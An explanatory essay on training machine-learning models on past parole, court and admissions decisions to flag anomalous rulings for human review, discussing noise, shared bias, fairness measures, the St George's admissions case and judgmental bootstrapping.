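# Using machine learning to correct past decisions rather than to forecast them

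## What is the difference between forecasting decisions and correcting them?

Courts, parole boards, benefit offices and hospitals make the same kinds of decision thousands of times and keep records of them. Researchers can use these records to build a statistical model of how the decisions were made, using machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Most people who build these models want to forecast something, such as how a judge will rule or whether a prisoner will reoffend, but a few want to find past decisions that were wrong.

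*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest statement of the second idea. Bell, a law professor, and three Stanford computer scientists observed that most machine learning in criminal law assesses the people being judged. They proposed using it to assess the decision-makers instead, and only after they have decided. "Recon" stands for reconnaissance, which means analysing a whole body of decisions to show which factors influenced them, and reconsideration, which means flagging individual decisions that look anomalous so that a person can review them.

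### A parole board and its records

Their test case was the California Board of Parole Hearings, which decides whether people serving life sentences may leave prison under supervision. At each hearing, a commissioner and a deputy question the candidate about their upbringing, the crime, their conduct in prison and their plans for release. The commissioner then announces a decision and gives reasons. Under state law, the board must "normally" grant parole and may refuse only a candidate who poses "an unreasonable risk to public safety". A refused candidate waits three to fifteen years for another hearing. The governor's office reviews every grant but, as Bell and colleagues learned from its staff, only a small fraction of refusals.

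*Project Recon* (Hong 2023), the dissertation that grew out of the same work, reports 35,105 hearings between 2007 and 2019, with about five million pages of transcripts, more than anyone can read. In 2019 alone, the board held 6,061 hearings and granted parole in 1,181 cases. Earlier researchers who studied California parole by hand read between 100 and 750 transcripts each. The regulations gave them little help in identifying similar cases because the fifteen factors listed are rather vague, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering".

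### From a transcript to a probability

The standard technique for learning from records like these is supervised learning. The data form a table with one row for each hearing. Most columns hold *features*, which are facts about the case, such as the offence, the years served, the number of rehabilitation programmes completed and the date of the last disciplinary write-up. Bell and colleagues planned to extract about fifty such facts from each transcript. One more column holds the *label*, which is the outcome the model has to reproduce. Here the label is 1 if the board granted parole and 0 if it refused. During *training*, the program adjusts the model's calculation until it produces the right label from the features as often as possible. The researcher then tries the model on a *test set*, made up of rows not used in training, to see whether the patterns hold in new cases.

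For a new case, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, the *predicted probability*. Bell and colleagues, for example, fitted a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to a sample of hearings from 2014 and 2015. The first question was whether a psychologist had rated the candidate a low risk. Among candidates rated medium or high, one branch contained those who had gone more than six years without a write-up. The board had refused sixty of them and granted parole to twenty-seven. If the tree stopped there, the predicted probability of parole for the next such candidate would be 27 out of 87, or about 0.31.

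That figure summarises what the board did with similar people. It carries no information about whether the board was right.

### Predicting the decision and predicting what follows it

Researchers use the phrase "predict outcomes" for two different situations. In the example above, the label is the board's own decision, so the tree is a *decision model*. An *outcome model* has a label that comes from later events, such as whether a released person was rearrested. A score of 0.31 from a decision model means that the board grants parole to about three in ten such candidates. The same score from an outcome model might mean that police later arrest about three in ten of them, which describes the behaviour of people other than the board.

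Of the two approaches, outcome models have a much longer history in parole. Prindle Institute's *An Algorithm Locked Me Up* traces them to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess suggested giving the Illinois parole board a summary sheet for each man, with the violation rate for every significant factor. By the 2000s, 26 American states used some form of risk assessment in parole decisions.

Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus have worked with both kinds of model. In *Machines Finding Injustice* (2020), they proposed training a model on a court's past rulings and using it to identify the rulings most at odds with the court's general practice. For *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, their study of the New York parole board, they instead trained models on whether people were arrested within three years of release and whether they were arrested for a violent felony.

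Decision labels are easier to get than outcome labels. Every hearing ends in a decision, so a decision model can use every hearing, but nobody can observe what a refused candidate would have done on release (researchers call this the selective labels problem). In much of law, there is no later event to check. Laqueur and Copus give the example of a judge deciding whether a workplace was a hostile environment, where nothing that happens afterwards settles whether the judge got it right.

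### One decision model, four users

If someone trained a good decision model on the California transcripts, what counts as success would depend on who used it.

A lawyer might use it to tell a client what the chances are, perhaps with a view to putting off a hearing that looks hopeless. For her the test is accuracy on hearings that have not yet happened: of the clients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent should get parole. It also has to manage this with information she can obtain beforehand, a condition that most published work fails. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, went through 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. Most of the others took the facts of each case from the final judgment, where the court had written them up with the result already in mind. The difference is large.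 In one experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, the best model scored 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that were available before the decision. (The score is F1, which combines how many of a model's positive calls were right with how many of the true positives it caught; 1 is perfect.)

The lawyer will also want the model to include anything that affects the result, whether or not it ought to. The most obvious example is the judge's identity. Zambrano (2025) found in *The Judge Variable* that, for French child custody appeals, the best models trained on a single judge's rulings reached an F1 of 92.85 per cent. A general model that ignored the judge's identity reached 82.63 per cent, although it was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. Chen and Eagel, cited by Medvedeva and McBride, added the weather and news trends to their model of asylum cases and reached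 up to 79 per cent accuracy.

If the board itself used the model to save money, granting parole whenever the predicted probability passed some threshold, high accuracy would show only that the model decides as the old board did. To work well, the system must make decisions that are correct under the statute and give candidates reasons they can challenge, but a decision model supplies neither correctness nor reasons. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues, who build such systems, describe them as making pattern-based guesses from the words in a case and call prediction "a very different task from actual decision-making". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) similarly argues that a well-tested model may warn an attorney about weaknesses in a brief, since the attorney can ignore it, but should not make decisions or final recommendations.

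A model is harder to assess when a commissioner looks at its prediction before deciding, because we have to measure whether she decides better with the prediction than without it. The prediction might alert a new commissioner that she is about to do something her colleagues rarely do, or it might equally tempt her to stop thinking and go along with them. We can't determine which from the model's accuracy alone. A recent pilot study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. This comparison measures how far the models and humans agree, but a commissioner's decisions could get better or worse at any level of agreement. Medvedeva and McBride would keep these tools away from judges, even from a judge who only wanted to check a ruling she had already drafted.

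The fourth user is a reviewer, who works after the hearing. He runs the model on past decisions, picks out those that depart from the usual pattern, and reads the transcripts. He has time for this in California because a refusal becomes final only 120 days after the hearing. The model works well for him if a second reading finds more real mistakes in the cases it flags than in cases drawn at random. Bell and colleagues recommend making this comparison periodically and adjusting the tool if the random cases contain more mistakes.

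The reviewer therefore wants a model that the lawyer would consider inferior. He leaves out the commissioner's name, and Laqueur and Copus would also leave out the time of day, the weather and whether the judge's football team won the night before. The prediction then averages over these factors and comes closer to what the court as a whole would decide. A model that reproduced every past ruling perfectly, including the effects of a judge's bad mood, would be useless to him because no decision would differ from its prediction.

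### "Predicting" hearings that are already over

Statisticians also use "predict" when they are not forecasting. Hong reports that the quality of a candidate's legal representation and the candidate's voice in the hearing dialogue both "significantly predict the parole outcome". The hearings had taken place years before, and their outcomes were known. Hong means that, among candidates who were otherwise alike on the recorded facts, these two factors were associated with the outcome more closely than chance would explain. This describes the board's past behaviour, but does not by itself prove that a better lawyer would have changed any particular decision.

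Shmueli (2010) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that statistical models serve separate goals, including causal explanation, prediction and description, and that researchers often conflate the first two. The parole data show why this matters for correcting decisions. Bell and colleagues produced a second decision tree from the same hearings with a slightly different algorithm. It split first on whether the candidate had a write-up in the last five years, while the original tree split first on the psychologist's rating. The two trees were about equally good at predicting other decisions, so the lawyer could use either. But a legislator who wanted to know what drives the board's decisions would get two different answers, and Bell and colleagues found almost no established method for determining which tree describes those decisions more faithfully.

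### What can be wrong with a past decision

Some mistakes are due to chance. Bell and colleagues imagine a commissioner who reacts more strongly than others to crimes with child victims. Two men with near-identical records, both convicted of such a crime, could get different decisions because only one of them came before that commissioner. Variation caused by irrelevant chance factors is called *noise*. Hong found it in the California system, where the assignment of a commissioner significantly influenced the result. A model trained on many commissioners' decisions can average out much of this noise.

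Averaging does not remove a *shared bias*, an error or prejudice that most decision-makers have in common. Suppose that nearly every commissioner is somewhat less willing to release Black candidates. Refusals of Black candidates would then be part of the normal pattern, so a model trained on that pattern would not flag an unjust one as unusual. Bell and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical. Studies of race and parole, including those in California, have given mixed results.

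To call a decision a mistake, a reviewer has to compare it with a *standard of correctness*. In their work on courts, Laqueur and Copus use colleagues' practice as the standard, so a ruling is an error "if most judges would think it is". Their New York study compares the parole board's decisions with later arrests. A reviewer can also use a legal or moral rule, and in California the legal rule and the practice seem to differ. By statute, California's board must normally grant parole, yet its figures for 2019 show about one grant for every five hearings. That does not prove that the board broke the law, because the same statute allows it to refuse anyone who poses an unreasonable risk. But if a candidate poses no such risk and belongs to a group that the board nearly always refuses, refusing him is correct by colleagues' practice and a mistake under the statute. A reviewer who relied on a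 decision model alone would probably never open his file.

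## When is it right for a model to reproduce past patterns?

Suppose a parole board grants parole to 40 per cent of white candidates and 30 per cent of Black candidates with otherwise identical records. A lawyer preparing a Black client for his hearing needs a model that predicts the 30 per cent. If a programmer has removed the racial gap to make the model fairer, it will predict about 35 per cent, and she will overstate her client's chances. The commissioner who decides the case should not let the gap influence the decision. A reviewer who looks at the case afterwards wants to know that the gap exists, but he does not want it in the benchmark he uses to check individual refusals.

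Whether a model should reproduce past patterns therefore seems to depend on its purpose. A forecast of a biased board's decisions must include the bias to be accurate, whereas a decision or correction that includes it repeats the wrong. This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle how far a decision-maker may follow the past, since courts routinely follow past decisions and consider it a virtue.

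### Holmes's client and Hart's judge

Lawyers had a version of this argument long before machine learning. In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in ethics but wants to stay out of trouble. Such a man wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do to him, not what principles a textbook derives. Holmes thought "law" meant only "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A decision model produces this kind of prophecy, and if the courts are prejudiced, the bad man needs the prophecy to reflect that.

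The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a judge cannot treat law as a prediction of what courts will do, because she would then be asking what she herself is about to do. She can make any prediction about her ruling true by ruling that way, so predicting gives her no reason to rule one way rather than another. Hart thought officials get such reasons by accepting rules as standards for their own conduct and other people's, an attitude he called the internal point of view. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he concluded that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats amounts to a rule.

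The California parole board must normally grant parole, but it usually refuses. A commissioner who refused a man parole because the board usually refuses men like him would be mistaking the board's habit for a rule.

A decision model learns from other people's rulings, so a judge who consults it learns something she didn't know about how her colleagues tend to rule. But she still has to work out whether they are right, so the model doesn't avoid Hart's circle. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, quotes the legal scholar Suksi, who argues that although the earlier decisions may have started from a provision of law, the new one starts from the pool of earlier decisions "rather than the legal norm".

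Holmes and Hart can both be right if Holmes is describing the client's problem and Hart the judge's. But the same prediction can reach both the client and the judge. McBride reports that a system for criminal cases in Shanghai can alert a judge when a draft judgment departs from earlier similar cases, and that judges in the French appeal courts of Douai and Rennes spent three months trying out software meant to make rulings less variable. A lawyer might happily pay for the prediction behind such an alert, but when a judge sees it before ruling, it pressures the judge to conform. The purpose that matters is therefore how people use the output, whatever the designer intended.

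### Automating a rule, a habit or a target

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask when an organisation is justified in automating a decision at all. They think this question should come before any comparison of how the system treats different groups. They also reject the common defence that human minds are black boxes too. Bureaucracies usually make these decisions, and they have procedures for giving reasons and hearing challenges because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read. A machine that takes over the work should meet the same expectations.

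What can go wrong depends on where the decision rule comes from. Sometimes the rule already exists in writing, as when a benefits agency turns its eligibility policy into software. This requires no machine learning, and the goal is to reproduce the rule faithfully, because the policy-making process gave it its authority. Failures occur in translating the policy into software. Programmers may make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy with policy of their own, and the software may leave no room for facts that nobody anticipated. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

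In other cases there is no written rule, only the informal judgment of experienced people, which a program learns to imitate from examples. Schools do this when they train software on essays that teachers have marked. The software can smooth out differences between strict and lenient teachers, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it may turn out "both too much like human decision makers and too different from them". It may learn teachers' prejudices and make them look like objective measurement, and it may also reach similar marks by a different route. Good essays tend to contain sophisticated vocabulary, so a program that rewards long words will agree with teachers fairly often without assessing whether the argument makes sense. Agreement with past marks therefore doesn't show that a program marks essays for good reasons.

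An organisation can also ignore past decisions and choose something to predict, such as the grades that applicants would get at college. The data then determine which criteria count and by how much. Barocas and colleagues call this predictive optimisation. An advantage over imitation is that every criterion has a justification, namely that it helps to predict the target. That justification is only as good as the target. In a well-known case, a healthcare system chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that its developers had trained to predict costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The usual lesson is that cost was a poor stand-in for health. Barocas and colleagues add that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the problem was its goal rather than a mismatch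 between the goal and the target.

They also point out that many supposedly objective targets are human judgments. An arrest, for example, depends on a police officer's decision. An outcome model trained on arrests therefore copies a pattern of policing, even though it doesn't copy the parole board.

Replacing the California board with a decision model would mean automating informal judgment, since commissioners have to interpret "unreasonable risk" case by case.

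### Is the argument over risk scores about purpose?

Courts in the United States use risk assessments, which are mostly simple outcome models, when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation claiming that one of these tools, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Researchers then spent several years arguing about which kinds of error should be equal across races. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argued that most of these researchers were asking the wrong question, and that the core dispute was about what the tools were for, not simply about bias or accuracy.

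They base their case partly on history. In the 1970s, American risk assessment turned to regression, a statistical method that weights a set of facts to best predict an outcome. The tools used facts that a person can't change, such as age and criminal history. Later designers added ones that a person can change, such as employment and drug use, to guide treatment as well as predict reoffending. But they kept using regression, which finds facts that predict an outcome whether or not they cause it. A score based on age and past convictions may give a judge grounds to keep someone in jail, but it won't help her work out what would make release safer.

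Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich to show how prediction can mislead people who want to intervene. In the example, intensive policing of a neighbourhood leads to more re-arrests and also makes residents resent the police, so resentment predicts re-arrest quite well. A prison might respond with courses to improve attitudes towards the law, but re-arrests would stay the same because the policing had not changed.

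Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to find facts that strongly predict reoffending, which researchers would treat as hypotheses about its causes. Researchers would test these hypotheses, ideally by assigning people at random to receive a programme or not. Where that is impossible, they could compare people who were similar beforehand but received different treatment. One study in Florida did this for electronic monitoring of released defendants and found that monitoring reduced new crimes, though least among violent offenders. Such evidence is scarce. A survey cited by Barabas and colleagues found that randomised experiments made up only 16 per cent of evaluations of criminal justice programmes in the United States. Joi Ito, one of the co-authors, put the proposal more simply in *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*, writing that society should use these methods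 to examine itself.

Barabas and colleagues are convincing about what the fairness debate left out, but they go too far when they propose that machine learning "should not be used for prediction". A judge with a defendant in front of her has to decide today whether to release him, and the results of a job-training experiment three years from now won't help her. Ito himself concedes that prediction can be useful. Bias and accuracy also still matter when the purpose is diagnosis. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, researchers who use arrest records to look for the causes of crime will partly find the causes of arrest.

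They mostly want to diagnose crime and how the justice system affects it, whereas Bell and colleagues' corrective use is meant to diagnose the decision-makers. The warning about causes applies to both proposals.

### Why a decision-maker might follow the past anyway

Hart's judge needs a reason, and sometimes the fact that earlier judges ruled a certain way is one. Barocas and colleagues take their main arguments for consistency from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who study arbitrariness in automated decisions. One is that people who are alike in the relevant respects are entitled to the same treatment unless someone can give a reason for the difference. Another is that inconsistency makes it hard to plan a life. A prisoner might spend six years avoiding write-ups and finishing courses because the board has always rewarded this. If his commissioner happens to care about neither, he loses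 the hearing and the benefit of six years of planning around decisions the board had let him rely on.

If consistency is the goal, a decision model might be better than the board it copies, because it would always give the same answer for two people with the same record. In legal systems where courts treat earlier rulings as binding, or at least weighty, such a model looks like an easy way to achieve the consistency that judges are already supposed to provide.

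It is hard to say which cases are alike. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the same book, compares precedent to a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand he uses or whether the hat goes under the seat. He manages because he has some idea of what adults care about and what a church is for. A program given a thousand such examples would have only the regularities, so if most of the fathers happened to be wearing grey coats, it might well treat the coat as part of the rule.

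A precedent also comes with reasons, so a later judge can decline to follow it in a case where those reasons don't apply. If she is given only a predicted probability of 0.31, she has no reasons to assess and can only accept or reject the number. This matters most in unfamiliar cases. Hart gives the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, where a child then arrives with an electric toy car. Nobody had this in mind when making the rule, so someone now has to choose between the child's fun and other people's quiet. A rule-maker who insists on fixing the answer beforehand settles the question "in the dark". Hart thinks every legal system has to trade off certainty against leaving some questions open, and a model that applies past patterns to every new case provides certainty but leaves no questions open.

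Creel and Hellman also distinguish inconsistency from another kind of arbitrariness, the lack of a good reason for the criterion. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach can apply this criterion with perfect consistency and still have no good reason for it. Past practice therefore justifies a decision only if there were good reasons for that practice, and a decision model cannot show that there were.

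### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, received about twelve applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), the program was supposed to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. A modern developer would leave the adjusting to a learning algorithm, but the aim would be the same. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial selection.

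The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed around 500 people a year, so this was roughly one applicant denied for every eight interviewed.

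Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes walking past an open door and seeing an administrator, William Evans, working on an application. Collier asked him to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse".

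Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. By the time of the editorial, St George's had offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

The program was excellent at forecasting what the selectors would do. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". That fairly explains where the prejudice came from, but it doesn't justify rejecting anyone. The program's consistency may even have made things worse for some people. Before the program, an applicant with a foreign name might by luck have got a selector who didn't hold it against her, but putting every form through the same calculation removed that chance.

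Comparing the school with its peers would not have exposed the problem either. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so a reviewer who judged St George's by other schools' practice would probably have praised it. The commission wanted the national application form to include a question about racial origin, because the share of minority students at a school means little without knowing their share of the applicants.

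The copied prejudice was useful, however, as evidence. Nobody could have asked a selector to mark one form twice, changing only the sex and race, and expected an honest answer. Collier could run that test on the program by having two entries changed. He later told a reader of his blog that St George's was different because the part racist people played there "was quantified". The program's explicit entries for sex and race helped. If Franglen had left them out and relied on, say, birthplace, applicants might have suffered much the same discrimination, with no obvious entry for Collier to change.

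The evidence had also been available for years. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential.

### Fairness measures that take the past as given

Developers today would probably test such a program for fairness before using it. Whether this would have helped depends on the test, since many common ones treat the past decisions as the correct answers.

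Suppose that 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications applied, and the staff invited 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A program that copies the staff perfectly will invite the same 50 people. One popular test, *equalised odds*, compares error rates between groups. Among applicants whom the staff invited, the program must invite the same proportion of men as of women, and likewise among those whom the staff rejected. The perfect copy passes because it invites everyone in the first set and no one in the second, for both sexes. Another test, *demographic parity*, compares the proportions of men and women invited, regardless of the staff's decisions. The program fails this test because it invites 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women.

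*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) classifies fairness measures by this difference. It calls a measure *bias preserving* if a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will always satisfy it, as with equalised odds, and *bias transforming* if such a model can fail it, as with demographic parity. Anyone who uses a bias-transforming measure therefore has to decide which existing inequalities are acceptable. Under a bias-preserving measure, the St George's program would have counted as fair if its correlation with the selectors had been 100 per cent.

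Wachter and colleagues connect this to two ideas of equality in European law. Formal equality means treating everyone the same from now on. Substantive equality also takes account of disadvantages that people bring with them, for instance by relying less on recommendation letters that some applicants could never have obtained. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so they recommend bias-transforming measures. They warn that an organisation that uses bias-preserving measures to make decisions about people can face a presumption of discrimination, which it would have to rebut or justify.

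Their recommendation makes most sense when the labels themselves are suspect, as past admissions and parole decisions are. If the label is a biopsy result showing whether a tumour was malignant, patients of every race should want a test with equally low error rates, and equal rates of diagnosis would be a strange goal. Bias-transforming measures also don't identify which individuals were wronged. In the example above, demographic parity reveals a gap of ten invitations, but a school could close it by inviting any ten women, including ones with weaker applications than those it had wronged. A reviewer can still use such a gap as a reason to start reading files. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, add that computer scientists and lawyers often leave their moral assumptions unstated, which makes it risky to draw a legal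 conclusion from any single measure.

| Purpose of the model | Reproducing past patterns is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a client what a court will probably do | Wanted, prejudice included | The client has to face the court as it is |
| Showing how a board has been deciding | Wanted | The pattern is what the investigator is looking for |
| Flagging single decisions for a second reading | Tolerable for sound practice, a defect for shared bias | A biased benchmark makes unjust decisions look normal |
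| Making or recommending the next decision | Tolerable if the old practice had reasons that still hold, otherwise a defect | Consistency can't justify a bad criterion |
| Looking for ways to reduce reoffending | Tolerable as a source of hypotheses | A good predictor may not be a cause |

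## How can a model trained on past decisions find the mistaken ones?

The St George's program copied the decisions of prejudiced selectors and repeated their prejudice. A decision model trained on a parole board's hearings also learns from fallible people, so it seems that it should repeat their mistakes rather than expose them.

A model trained on past decisions can find mistaken ones if the mistakes don't all go the same way. Laqueur and Copus recall a regional fair where 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Some guessed too high and others too low, so most of the error cancelled out, and the average guess was one pound off. A decision model averages rulings in a similar way. If harsh and lenient judges hear the same sorts of case, the prediction falls somewhere between them, and an unusually harsh ruling stands out against it. A shared bias doesn't cancel out, so this method can't find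 it.

Some noise comes from differences between judges, but the economists Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the same judge also treats cases differently from day to day. A model trained on a single judge's rulings can average out this daily variation. Averaging out the differences between her and her colleagues requires training the model on their rulings as well.

### From old rulings to a ranked list

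Laqueur and Copus designed their method for appeals. Courts can't give every case a full second hearing, so they have to choose which cases get one. Some rely on filing fees to discourage people with weak cases, which is hard on the poor. Others have staff briefly review each file, which is expensive and produces its own errors. Laqueur and Copus proposed having a model rank the decisions instead.

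The first step is to train a decision model on all the court's past rulings. The lower court's rulings are the recommended training data even when other judges will do the reviewing, because these rulings are more numerous and the model will then be applied to the same kind of case it was trained on.

The second step is to leave out chance factors such as the judge's identity. Suppose one asylum judge grants 95 per cent of a certain kind of claim, another grants 55 per cent, and each hears half of them. A model that includes the judge's name predicts 0.95 for a claimant before the first judge and 0.55 for a claimant before the second. Without the name, it predicts 0.75 for both. This only works if claims are assigned to the two judges more or less at random. If the court sends its doubtful claims to the second judge, her lower grant rate partly reflects the claims, and leaving out her name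 removes information about their merits.

All other recorded facts can stay in, including ones the judges never used. The model then gives each case a predicted probability *p* of a favourable ruling. The *degree of error* is |*d* − *p*|, where *d* is the actual ruling (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable). Laqueur and Copus give the example of an asylum claim with a predicted probability of 0.95. If the judge granted it, the degree of error is 0.05 and there is little reason to review the case. If the judge refused it, the degree of error is 0.95 and the case goes near the top of the list.

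Laqueur and Copus read this number as the estimated share of judges who would disagree with the ruling. They imagine a court in which every judge votes on every case many times, on good days and bad ones. No real court could do this, so the model estimates the result from what judges did in similar cases. A court could then set a threshold for review. They suggest 0.5 where the higher court decides the question afresh and 0.8 where it overturns only clear errors.

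### Three kinds of case

To show which rulings come out on top, Laqueur and Copus imagine a court with three types of case. People with type X cases win 90 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent lose because they got a harsh judge or a judge in a harsh mood. In type Y, people win only 10 per cent of the time, thanks to a lenient judge or mood. Type Z cases divide the judges, and people win half of them. With 100 cases of each type, the court's record would look like this:

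| Type | Favourable rulings | Degree of error of each | Unfavourable rulings | Degree of error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Y | 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Z | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

Suppose the court has time to review 20 of the 300 rulings. The ranking selects the ten losses in type X and the ten wins in type Y. A second judge drawn at random from the same court would disagree with about 18 of these 20, compared with about six of 20 rulings chosen at random. Laqueur and Copus point out that if a screen selected only errors, the reviewers could decide each case by coin toss and still leave the court with fewer errors than before.

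The ranking picks out lenient decisions as well as harsh ones. Ten of the 20 rulings are wins that most judges would have refused. Bell and colleagues' examples are all people refused parole, but a board that used the degree of error without changing it would also get a list of people it had treated unusually generously.

Type Z is more troubling because fifty people lost cases that another judge might well have decided in their favour, compared with ten in type X. But every ruling in type Z has the same degree of error, so the list gives no reason to reopen one rather than another. Laqueur and Copus's definition doesn't count any of these rulings as a mistake, because no majority would reject it, but they suggest that a court might review such cases to develop the law by settling the question that divides the judges. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests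 that this problem may be common, since irrelevant factors tend to have more influence on judges who have only weak preferences about the facts of the case. If that is right, noise does the most damage in the cases where this method is least useful for identifying who was wronged.

A yes-or-no ruling also doesn't show how sure the judge was. A grant she nearly refused and one she never doubted both appear as 1. Laqueur and Copus therefore think the approach may work even better for decisions on a scale, which show more of what the judge thought.

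### When is the majority right?

Laqueur and Copus assess whether a decision is correct by comparing it with how the judge's colleagues decide, because lawyers rarely agree on an objectively correct answer and appeals already exist to enforce the view of a larger group of judges. They accept that a lone judge may have a good argument against all the others, but their method would still put her ruling at the top of the list of suspected mistakes.

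They justify giving the collective view this weight with a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that each judge has a 60 per cent chance of deciding correctly and that the judges' votes are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of three judges is correct if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. The probability rises to 75 per cent with eleven judges and about 98 per cent with 101.

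The theorem has two conditions. The first, in its classic form, is that every judge must be right more than half the time, though an average above one half is enough. If the average falls to 40 per cent, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three judges is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. A court can meet this condition overall and fail it for one kind of case. Parole commissioners might be right about most candidates but usually wrong about, for example, people who maintain their innocence. A model that averages their decisions would then be wrong about those people more often than a single commissioner would be.

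The other condition is that the judges vote independently. If 101 judges all copy the most senior one, they are right only as often as she is. More realistically, suppose that a psychological report misleads every judge in one case out of five, and that each judge is right 75 per cent of the time in the rest. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, as before, but the majority can never be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many judges vote. Members of a parole board read the same risk ratings and may have had the same training, so their votes are unlikely to be fully independent. Laqueur and Copus themselves cite a paper in which Franz Dietrich argues that the theorem's premises cannot be justified at the same time.

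The theorem therefore gives a reviewer reason to trust the court's average over a decision one judge made on a bad day, but much less reason to trust that average on a question the whole court may have misunderstood.

### Models that beat the experts they copy

The idea of correcting people with a model of their own judgment is about a century old. Researchers first used it in the early 1900s to predict the quality of corn crops. The psychologist Robyn Dawes named it *bootstrapping* in 1971, and it is now usually called judgmental bootstrapping. The researcher records an expert's judgments on many cases, along with the facts the expert had, and uses regression to find how much weight the expert seems to give each fact. The formula judges the cases in the expert's place. It never has access to the right answers.

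A formula trained on an expert's ratings can do better than the expert, because it applies her rule the same way every time. Suppose her ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with the truth (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the formula's ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with hers. If the variation in her ratings that the formula doesn't reproduce is all noise, the formula's correlation with the truth is 0.30 divided by 0.80, or about 0.38. If some of that variation reflects knowledge, such as something she noticed about the patient, the gain shrinks and may become a loss.

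Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out the conditions under which a model of a person's judgments will be more accurate than the person. He checked them against the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using a personality questionnaire, and presented the results as evidence for a way to improve on clinical judgment. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that such "bootstrapping" models had used facts that can be coded as numbers to predict outcomes better than human judges did.

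Dawes also claimed, in his paper's subtitle, "the superiority of random linear models to real judges". The weights in these models are more or less arbitrary rather than estimated from an expert's judgments, but each fact is coded so that a higher number always favours the same outcome. If such a model also beats the judges, a bootstrapping model's success doesn't prove that it has captured their expertise. It may be enough to know which facts count in someone's favour and to count them consistently.

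A model can also outperform experts and still predict poorly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares an admissions committee's ratings of students with the ratings that faculty gave the same students later. The correlation was 0.19, so the committee's ratings accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the later ones. A statistical model, though not a bootstrapping one, accounted for about four times as much, which still left most of the variation unexplained. Dawes describes it as typical of psychological research that the model does better than the people and both correlations are low.

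There is similar evidence from judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, is mainly about an outcome model for bail in New York City. But they also trained a model on the judges' own release decisions, and this decision model did better than the judges. They attribute this to judges responding to noise as if it were information. In New York, the judges' departures from their usual pattern seem to have done more harm than good, even though a bail judge can see things about a defendant that are missing from the data.

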